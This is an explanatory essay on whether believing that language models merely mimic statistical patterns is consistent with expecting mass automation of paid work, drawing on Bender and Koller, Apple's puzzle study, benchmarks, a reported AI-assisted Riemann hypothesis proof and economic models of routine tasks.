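# Can You Expect Mass Automation While Believing Language Models Are Mere Statistical Mimics?

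## The two beliefs and the four ways to combine them

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have argued over whether these programs have some kind of intelligence or only recombine patterns from the text they were trained on. People have also argued over how the programs will affect paid work. Views on these two questions can be combined in four ways. People often treat calling a model a mimic as a reason to expect little economic change, and calling it intelligent as a reason to expect upheaval. But some people expect a mimic to transform office work, and others imagine a machine that outperforms humans at everything and still leaves most of them employed.

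### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Training begins with a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. Developers run this text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The usual penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100.

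This stage yields a "base model", which makes a poor chatbot. For *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, an article in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early base model. Instead of answering, it continued the sentence and invented a president who resigned under fire, because more history prose usually follows a fragment like that.

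Developers then train the model further on requests paired with good responses, so that it treats "answer in iambic pentameter" as an instruction rather than as text to continue. They also use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. The reward may come from people rating one answer above another, or from a check that a computer can run, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a piece of code passes its tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely, even if no person wrote anything like them. Teddy Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits reinforcement learning in general with making models better at long chains of reasoning and at using tools (Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*).

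Piper concludes that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors. One reader objected in a comment that they are exactly that at every stage, since further training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right that the models still output next-token probabilities, but after the first stage, the training target changes from matching existing text to gaining approval or succeeding.

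An agent is a language model connected to other software, so that its output can open a file, run a program or search the web. The results come back to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Piper had an agent modify a video game. When the game crashed, the agent found the screenshot of the error message, identified the fault and fixed it. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute describes agents less flatteringly as "simply LLMs that have been linked together or given access to other applications" (*The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*).

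### A belief about machines and a belief about work

People who call a language model a statistical mimic claim that it only reproduces and recombines patterns from its training data. The best-known label for this view is "stochastic parrot", which the linguist Emily Bender and co-authors coined in 2021 for a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Bender remains as critical in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where she argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and classes language models among machines for generating synthetic media. In October, Norman Lewis argued in spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026) that even the most advanced models cannot think or reason as humans do.

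General intelligence, the opposite extreme from mimicry, is the ability to learn and perform well across the full range of human cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A system could do much more than copy and still fall well short of it. "Mimic" also has several meanings, which lead to different predictions.

The belief about work is that mass automation is coming, meaning that machines will do a large share of the tasks that people now do for pay. That definition leaves open what happens to the people. Displacement means that a worker loses a task or a job because a machine or program now does it, and losing a task is much milder than losing a job. The economist Noah Smith observes in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* that software engineers now mainly check and maintain code that AI writes. They have lost the central task of their occupation, but so far they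 are still needed.

Unemployment and growth are also separate matters. Tawil gives the example of a shop in which four checkout kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. Suppose each cashier served 20 customers an hour and the kiosks together serve the same 80. Output per worker has quadrupled, the shop sells no more than before, and at least three cashiers have lost their jobs. Unemployment rises only if they look for other work and fail to find it. The economy grows faster only if they produce something else or the shop's savings fund other production. Someone who says that AI will have "large effects" could mean any of these outcomes.

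### The four combinations

**Mimic and large effects.** The economist Paul Krugman held this view in a *New York Times* column, *Will A.I. transform the economy, and if so, how?* (2023). He wrote that generative AI "isn't really intelligent" and amounts to extrapolation from pattern recognition, or "souped-up autocorrect", but that much of what skilled workers do is arguably souped-up autocorrect too. He found it plausible that AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 15 percent over a decade, as Goldman Sachs had estimated. McDermid, in *The AI boom will wipe out jobs*, reported that Krugman said on a podcast that AI "could displace a lot of jobs."

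This position is milder than it may sound. In the column, Krugman saw no reason to expect mass unemployment, and in June 2025 he still denied that the technology was intelligent but said that whether it was truly revolutionary was "up in the air" (Krugman, in *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*). The programmer Kyle Kingsbury has taken the same position more recently. In *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, Kingsbury (2026) compares language models to a phone's autocomplete and ridicules the idea that they match even a median human. He still expects them to change work and the economy in all kinds of ways, though he doesn't estimate how large the change will be.

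**Mimic and small effects.** The economist Lars Christensen wrote in Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) that "AI is a tool, not a thinker." Christensen expects AI to automate the routine part of office work and leave the rest to people. Although the title covers only the next two years, Christensen sees no reason to expect mass unemployment from AI at all.

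**Intelligent and large effects.** In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk writes that in most fields AI systems "now rival all but the most gifted humans" and that comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution is conservative. According to Tawil, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

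**Intelligent and small effects.** Noah Smith, quoted in IC2 Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?*, accepts that AI may someday surpass humans at "every conceivable task". He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the vast majority of people will still have well-paid jobs then, many of them similar to the jobs of 2024. Smith is describing future AI, not today's models, and the small effect is on employment; output could still grow enormously. Academic economists in a survey that Tawil cites come closer to expecting small effects overall. On average, they foresee much more capable AI by 2030 without dramatically different economic outcomes.

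### Why people tie the two beliefs together

Scherer explicitly bases doubts about mass job loss on how the models work, a connection most people leave implied. In Scherer's account, the models predict the text a user expects to see and understand nothing about the world, including the difference between true and false. Their errors are therefore intrinsic, and engineering cannot remove them. Agents often repeat and amplify those errors. Scherer concludes that such systems do badly wherever accuracy matters, so they fail to raise productivity, and raising productivity is the basic way automation eliminates jobs.

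The argument is weakest where it moves from "errors are intrinsic" to "the systems are no use where accuracy matters". A process that always produces some errors can still be useful if the errors are few or if checking for them takes little effort. Both can be measured, and once they are, the argument no longer depends on whether the systems understand anything. Piper's agent did find and fix a fault. One success doesn't refute a claim about what often happens, but it does mean that the frequency has to be counted and can't be derived from the training method. Scherer also cites studies in which companies saw no return on their AI spending. Those results bear directly on jobs, whether or not the models understand anything.

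Christensen reasons similarly, comparing a language model to a regression, the standard statistical method for estimating one quantity from others. Christensen argues that the final 5 to 10 percent of a task needs abstract thought, which pattern-matching cannot supply. But much of the article is about obstacles that even a highly intelligent machine would face, namely the cost of computing power and energy and the years companies take to reorganize.

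Mounk, arguing from the other side, also links the two beliefs, treating "AI is just a stochastic parrot" and "AI won't have that much impact" as two degrees of the same denialism. Yet Mounk replies to the parrot charge that if chatbots do in a moment what took skilled people weeks, that will transform the world regardless of how they do it, so AI's impact doesn't depend on whether the charge is true. Piper, who never wants to hear the phrase "stochastic parrot" again, concedes that dropping it settles nothing about the labor market. Skeptics also disagree about AI's future. Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a sympathetic survey of the movement, includes both people who think AI will soon be discarded and people, Bender among them, who regard its power as significant and dangerous.

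### The Carnegie map of the jobs debate

Tawil sorts the prominent views on AI and jobs into three camps, and argues that the camps disagree about when AI will reliably complete many work tasks and about how strong the forces that create new jobs are.

| Camp | Reliable AI for many work tasks | Creation of new jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek, Sam Altman, Mustafa Suleyman |
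| The patient | More than 10 years away | Moderate | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu |
| The excited | Views vary | Strong | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor |

On timing, the alarmed camp points to steady gains from more computing power and better training, and expects employers to want systems that can work around the clock and need no health insurance. The patient camp expects automation to take longer for three reasons. Models still fail at many long and complex tasks. They are also unreliable, and even if a system is right 99 percent of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work. Finally, firms need years to rebuild their procedures around a new tool. Factories took more than four decades to make the most of electricity.

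The tests available to Tawil supported both camps. Expert judges compared GPT-5.4's work with a human's on 220 professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, and 83 percent of the time they rated it as equal or better. On Scale AI's Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that would each take a person several days, the best system met the human standard on about 4 percent of projects. Both figures date from March 2026 and may be outdated, because the field changes quickly.

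The excited expect new jobs from three sources: employers will rebuild existing jobs around the tasks AI cannot do, cheaper production will leave people with more money to spend on things like hospitality, therapy and construction, and new kinds of business will appear. Whether an industry keeps its workers depends largely on how much more people buy when prices fall. If software becomes cheaper and customers want far more of it, the industry may keep its programmers. Farmhands lost their jobs because people did not eat enough extra food to keep them employed. Within this camp, Andreessen, a venture capitalist, declares that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will" and foresees a record boom, while Autor, an economist, offers only "an argument about what is possible."

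Neither of Tawil's questions is about whether a model understands anything, so the belief that models are mimics can affect someone's place on the map only as a reason to expect reliable AI later. Many in the patient camp already expect it later without holding that belief, because of error rates and slow-moving companies. The map also depends on the assumption that employers wait for AI to be reliable before they replace people. The writer Cory Doctorow would disagree. In Pluralistic's *AI can't do your job* (2025), he warned that a salesman can still convince your boss to replace you with a chatbot that can't do your job. Someone who agrees with him can expect AI to displace many workers even if it does their jobs badly, and doesn't clearly fit any of the three camps.

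### Steps for judging a pair of beliefs

The first step is to restate the claim about the models as a prediction of which tasks the system will fail at and how often, because "it is only a mimic" does not yet predict anything.

The claim about work also needs a quantity and a date. Seel's *The Work Ahead* lists five questions that people tend to treat as one: whether AI can technically do a job, whether that AI is on the market, whether anyone will deploy it, whether workers will lose their positions, and over what timeframe. A forecast that covers only technical ability does not predict layoffs.

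Once both claims are in that form, they conflict if the forecast requires the machine to do a task that the claim about the models rules out. Krugman's two beliefs are compatible, because the work he expects to be automated is the same work he considers autocorrect. This shows only that both beliefs can be true. Testing whether they are true requires turning them into figures for output and jobs, then comparing those figures with what has happened to employment and with the record of earlier forecasts of the same kind.

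## What calling a language model a mimic commits you to

Critics who call language models mimics may be making any of four claims, only two of which give a reason to think some jobs are safe.

| Claim | What it means | What it predicts about work |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding | The model attaches no meaning to the words it handles | Nothing |
| Text prediction | Developers trained the model to predict text | Nothing, without a further argument |
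| Recombination | The model rearranges what it has seen and fails on new problems | Work that involves new problems is safe |
| Unreliability | The model makes errors that training cannot remove | Work in which errors are costly is safe |

When a chatbot gets an easy question wrong, that is evidence that it is unreliable. People often conclude that it also understands nothing, and so will never do anything original. But whether the model understands its words and whether it can solve a new problem are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

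### The octopus test

The standard argument that language models understand nothing comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to get across. To understand *e* is to recover *i*. A program trained only on text is given many *e*'s but never an *i*, so they argue that it cannot learn which intent goes with which expression, however much text it gets.

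They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at statistics, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands. Once it can predict B's replies well, it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk without trouble. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and the octopus fails to help.

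The bear example matters for work because it turns a claim about meaning into a claim about performance. An older thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese room of 1980, keeps the two separate. A person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rule books, and does it so well that no outsider can tell. An employer who used the room to answer letters would have no reason to complain about the replies. If such a room is possible, we can't predict the quality of a system's output from its lack of understanding.

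Bender and Koller reject Searle's starting point for any system that learns from form alone. They argue that people constantly have new things to say about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the recombination claim, which they add to the claim about understanding. It rests on the assumption that a system without meaning can handle a new message only if it has already stored the answer.

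They also tried GPT-2 on the bear problem. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Then they had it complete "Three plus five equals". Over five attempts the answers included seven, six, ten and five, and Bender and Koller concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". But GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on next-token prediction and released the same year as their paper, could add two-digit numbers. Their claim about what a pure language model couldn't do was therefore soon disproved. This doesn't affect their claim about meaning, because they define meaning by what a system's words connect to, and a correct sum is no evidence about that.

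Bender and Koller themselves noticed an awkward case, translation programs that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired translations. They wrote that if these programs ever became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, a surprising consequence of their argument would be that accurate translation does not require understanding. Employers pay people for accurate translation, so on Bender and Koller's account, a machine that understands nothing might do a paid job well.

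### What training on text rules out

Developers train language models to predict text, at least at first. But the training target determines only which outputs the process favors, not what the program has to compute to produce them. Being able to add helps a model give a high probability to the right token after "Three plus five equals", and following a proof helps it predict the next line. Anyone who thinks that prediction can never lead to such abilities needs a separate argument, which is usually the octopus thought experiment again.

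The octopus argument also covers less than people assume. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they state that their argument doesn't apply once the training data includes more than form. For example, they argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never shown a program running, has no way to learn what the code does. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner that could recognize and interpret the tests might conceivably learn the meaning of Java from them.

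Reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its code passes tests supplies the same information more directly. By Bender and Koller's standard, then, current coding models have had access to more than form, at least for code. It is harder to settle whether human ratings also connect ordinary words to what people mean by them.

### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the race to build ever larger language models. It raises concerns about the energy this takes, the prejudices in text from the internet, and people's readiness to treat fluent text as if somebody had meant it. The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears late in the paper, and describes a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning.

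This definition joins two claims. The first, that the model works "without reference to meaning", is about understanding, and Bender and colleagues cite the octopus paper for it. The second, that the model is "stitching together sequences" it has observed, is about recombination. The evidence for the second claim came from tests that models had passed for the wrong reasons. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments by relying on telltale words. When researchers added items that negated part of the originals, its score fell to chance. This is good evidence about BERT and that test, and a reason to check any high score, but later models have to be tested separately.

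The paper also describes a case of unreliable output, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned "good morning" in a Facebook post into "attack them". The translation was fluent, so readers had no sign of the error. The case shows that people were already acting on the software's output, though one mistake can't show that training will never remove such mistakes. Bender and colleagues were worried because they expected language models to spread. Their argument doesn't imply that language models will stay out of the workplace, even if they are only mimics.

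"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes closest to setting a limit on what language models can do when it remarks that they succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. This remark yields a forecast only if someone lists those tasks in advance. If the list grows whenever a model succeeds at something, the remark is compatible with any outcome. The list would also be long from the start, because programming, drafting contracts and writing formal proofs all consist largely of manipulating form.

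### Apple's puzzles

The best-known experimental case for recombination came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Ordinary mathematics tests were no use to them, since the questions and answers may already be in the training data. They wanted problems they could make harder one notch at a time, and chose four puzzles:

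- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one empty space, in at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
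- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A program checked every move. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

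Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have rarely seen larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web has fewer examples of them. If they are right, success depended much more on how familiar a puzzle was than on how hard it was, as the recombination claim predicts.

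Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple had given the models zero on those puzzles. Lawsen also objected to requiring every move of the Tower of Hanoi to be written out. At ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, and models sometimes stopped listing moves with a note that this was to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, four models were nearly always right, though the number of trials was small.

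Including impossible puzzles was a mistake, and the scores on them are worthless. But the three-pair puzzle has a solution, and Claude still missed it. On Tower of Hanoi, most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, well within the output limit, so they hadn't run out of space. Lawsen acknowledges this and answers that the models chose to stop early. The test that asked for a program leaves open whether models only recombine their training data, because the short program for Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. The program result is still more relevant for anyone interested in work, because an employer with a computer wouldn't ask for thousands of moves by hand.

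Compounding errors may explain part of the collapse. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and any error makes the answer wrong, its chance of getting an answer of *T* tokens right is *p*ᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, that is about 37 percent when *p* is 0.9999 and less than 0.005 percent when *p* is 0.999. Compounding can't explain all of the collapse, since Claude sometimes went wrong within 50 moves on 12 disks after getting through more than 100 moves on ten. But remedying small errors can help a great deal. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built around language models, which completed a task of more than a million steps, the length of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, without a mistake, where a single model would almost certainly have failed.

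Voting is one way to get such a gain, because it can make a system more reliable without changing the model. Suppose a model gets a step right 99 percent of the time, and the system takes the majority answer from three attempts. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000, compared with once in 100 for a single attempt.

Other tests also no longer separate people from models as they once did. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles about space, time and social life, written so that memorized knowledge alone isn't enough to answer them. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent. The team noted on its website that they outscored every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9 percent, but has since crossed that sentence out.

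### The Riemann hypothesis

Success on puzzles can always be attributed to puzzles in the training data. Open problems in mathematics are a better test because there is no answer to copy. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, predicts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie, which affects how closely a simple formula can estimate the number of primes up to a given number. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie where Riemann expected. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised that figure to 67.2 percent.

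On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organizations behind Lean and its library confirmed the next day that the proof is correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) jokingly titled his response *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then added a note for readers who thought the title was meant as an insult to the machines.

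In its strong form, the recombination claim is that a model can't solve a problem unless it has seen the solution or something very close to it. The proof refutes that, because there was no published proof to imitate. Alessandro Masullo has been working on a different proof, but he released the 940-page manuscript only after Alpöge's announcement and says it is far from ready. The result wasn't a fluke either, since De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* also lists an OpenAI proof in September on the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, and hundreds of OpenAI solutions to other open questions in October. Scientific American reports a dispute over how much of the Navier-Stokes proof was the machine's own work.

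A defender can reply that the Riemann proof is still recombination, since it puts known steps in a new order. That is true in a sense, but it is true of any proof, because each step has to follow from axioms and earlier results. If rearranging old material can settle the most famous open problem in mathematics, then a model's reliance on old material is no longer a reason to expect it to fail on new problems. Without that expectation, the claim that models only recombine has no bearing on what work they can do.

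One can still defend a weaker claim, that models may be less inventive in fields where they get less practice and feedback. Some evidence for this comes from research work, where a computer can't check the result.

### How skeptics answered the proof

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticized language models for years. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but disputes nearly everything people inferred from it.

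Marcus first objects that Claude didn't do it alone. Alpöge steered the work for months, and Marcus believes that current AI could not have managed without such help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Marcus has a point about independence, but it doesn't save the recombination claim. An expert working with Claude solved a problem that experts without it had failed to solve since 1859, and Claude's contributions weren't limited to what was already familiar.

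His better objection is about checking a model's answers. The proof depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who says that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Marcus is conceding here that a model can find something new, but he doubts that it is reliable enough to trust where no computer can check its answers.

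Marcus also compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but changed little outside chess. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used the same match to describe the Navier-Stokes proof, but as a sign of upheaval. Marcus's comparison is weaker than it seems because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and letters. The comparison fits the special-purpose tools around Claude better.

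De Toffoli and Duede instead argue that people must be able to share a proof, follow it and gain insight from it. Alpöge's proof so far doesn't meet that standard. It would fill about 60,000 pages (the 250,000 that Alpöge first announced, and that Marcus repeats, was a joke), and hardly any of it is readable. Mathematicians have good reason to share this complaint, but it is about what people understand and has no bearing on whether machines can settle open problems.

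The debate over whether Claude understands anything is in the same position. Someone who believed in October that the models attach no meaning to their words has no reason to stop believing it because of a theorem. It is also still true that the models' training began with predicting text. Nothing that happened in 2026 contradicted either claim.

### Errors that nobody catches

Aaronson mentions that so far nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have been withdrawn. This supports Marcus on checking. Within a single field, AI produces both errors and reliable results, and the checker accounts for much of the difference.

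*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, measures how often leading models fail at things that almost anyone can do. It uses 544 prompts, in groups of four close variants. One task is to look at some coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. Another is to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

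Part of that drop is multiplication again, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four independent questions in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The exam is also harder than everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The scores therefore aren't error rates for simple tasks in general. Vision accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Accounting software doesn't need to count objects in pictures, but any process that runs unattended has to get each step right every time, and one impressive demonstration is weak evidence that it will.

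The research group Epoch AI tested models on something closer to a job. It gave them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards it applies to employees. In an earlier attempt by one of its researchers, AI had failed every task. By October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task.

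In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious flaw in a system meant to check itself. These failures are the evidence for the weaker recombination claim. The evidence comes from one small employer with an unusual line of business, but a month that began with models missing Epoch's standard and ended with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be hard to explain if ability were a single quantity, the same for tasks with an automatic check as for tasks that need a colleague's judgment.

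The unreliability claim is right that current models make errors, including silly ones, often enough to matter. But nobody has shown the much stronger claim that training can never remove these errors. On Epoch's tasks, the best average rose by 17 points from one version of Claude to the next. Even if some errors are permanent, they won't prevent the automation of every job in which mistakes are serious. A mistake invalidates a proof, for example, but Lean catches it. Permanent errors would prevent automation only where they are both serious and hard to notice, and where the employer cares about them, which Doctorow would not take for granted.

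Someone who calls language models mimics because they are unreliable should still expect them to take over some work, and more of a programmer's tasks than of a tax adviser's. Both jobs demand accuracy, but a failed test can expose a bug within minutes, while a mistake in a tax return may not surface until an audit years later.

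## How a machine can take over work it does not understand

Employers pay for results, such as a correct tax return or a parcel in the right van. If a machine can produce the result, even by a different method from a person's, it can take over the task whether or not it understands anything. That is the main argument for expecting mass automation from a statistical mimic. Economists were slow to reach it because their standard account of automation long assumed that a machine could do only what a person could explain.

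### The routine-task rule

The standard account comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). Autor, Levy and Murnane began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched onto cards. Computers had since become enormously faster and cheaper, but they argued that a computer, like the loom, still carried out stored instructions that fixed every step in advance. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. They argued that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make people more useful in most other office work.

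| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with information | Record-keeping, calculation, the work of a bank teller | Replace many workers |
| Routine, by hand | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace many workers |
| Nonroutine, with information | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing | Make workers more productive |
| Nonroutine, by hand | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect |

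The nonroutine tasks seemed safe from automation because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell." A good salesperson notices that a customer is about to walk away but can't list the signs. If nobody can state the steps, no programmer can write them down for a machine to follow.

In the economists' model this protection was also worth money. Output *Q* is

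*Q* = (*L*ᴿ + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ × (*L*ᴺ)ᵝ

where *L*ᴿ is routine labor, *L*ᴺ is nonroutine labor, *C* is computing, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computing adds directly to routine labor, so a firm can swap one for the other, and the routine wage falls with the price of computers. Nonroutine labor stands outside the bracket. Computers can't replace it, and every additional computer raises its value. If β is 1/2 and the total inside the bracket quadruples, an extra hour of nonroutine work produces twice as much as before.

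The rule fitted the computers of its time. In American data for 1960 to 1998, routine work began to shrink in the 1970s while analysis and communication grew, most of all in the industries that were computerizing fastest. The model could explain 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college graduates after 1970. Autor and colleagues described the need for explicit instructions as a limit "at present", and in a footnote they mentioned neural networks as a technology still under development.

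### The AI fallacy

In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (2017), the economist Daniel Susskind collected tasks, including driving and medical diagnosis, that were considered beyond machines until machines began doing them. In 2013, for example, Autor and a co-author classed taking orders and waiting tables as beyond machines. Later that year, the restaurant chains Chili's and Applebee's announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In 2015, Autor gave the example of identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app for that came out within months.

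Autor argued that these tasks had been more routine than they looked. People follow rules they can't state, and a program can learn those rules from examples. The lawyer Dana Remus and Frank Levy, one of Autor's co-authors in 2003, made the same argument about judges, whose decisions may not feel routine to them even though a statistical model can extract the pattern. On this account, the 2003 rule still holds, but more tasks count as routine than people had thought.

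Susskind thinks this is incomplete, because the rules people follow are only some of the rules that would get a task done, and a machine can follow others that no person uses, even unconsciously. He doubts the assumption, which Autor spelled out in 2014, that a programmer must first fully understand how to perform a task and then write a program that simulates those steps. Without that assumption, a task isn't protected from automation just because experts can't explain how they do it. Tasks that people can't explain may even be easier to automate. The AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, and those are often the tasks people can't explain.

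In *The Future of the Professions* (2018), Daniel Susskind and his father Richard use the term "AI fallacy" for the mistaken belief that a system can match experts only by replicating how they think. They admit they once held this belief. In the 1980s Richard worked with Phillip Capper, the leading authority on a British law about late claims for damage, and turned Capper's explanations into a program that told people whether they could still sue. Anyone who builds systems that way will expect expert chess to be impossible for a machine, because Garry Kasparov can offer a few tips on how he plays but after that has to appeal to intuition.

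In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without any explanation from him of how he played. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, according to the Susskinds (Kasparov put it at 200 million), while a great player considers about 100 in a turn.

Susskind and Susskind's medical example is a system from Stanford that judges from a photograph whether a patch of skin is cancerous, about as accurately as dermatologists do. It is a neural network trained on 129,450 past cases, more than any doctor sees in a lifetime. They describe it as searching through those cases for similarities. It doesn't look the cases up again after training, but that makes no difference to their argument. The training required pictures labelled as cancerous or not, but not any doctor's reasons for the diagnosis.

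Professionals often reply that their work takes judgment. The Susskinds argue that people want judgment because they want help with uncertainty, and that a machine may be better at providing it. One program predicts the decisions of the US Supreme Court as accurately as leading legal scholars, using 200 years of cases and up to 240 facts about each, though it understands nothing about the law. The argument is persuasive where there are long records of similar cases, as there are for the court and the skin clinic. But people also ask for judgment when nothing like their situation has come up before, and neither example is much evidence that a machine can help them then.

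The charge of fallacy is a little unfair to the 2003 paper. In a footnote, Autor and colleagues also call it a fallacy to think that a computer must reproduce everything a person does in order to take over the person's task. Cash machines had replaced much of what bank tellers did, although they couldn't check a signature or make polite conversation. But Autor and colleagues missed that a machine could replace the entire method, including the part nobody could describe.

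Susskind's own rule is that machines will take over tasks that are "routinisable", meaning that somebody can compose a routine for a machine to perform them, whether or not it resembles the human way. The rule is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to apply, because it is hard to tell whether a task is routinisable until the routine exists. In a lecture, *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Susskind gives up drawing boundaries and recommends assuming that AI will gradually take on more and more tasks. That assumption may be sensible, but the AI fallacy doesn't establish it, because there may be a good reason to think a job is safe even if one common reason is bad.

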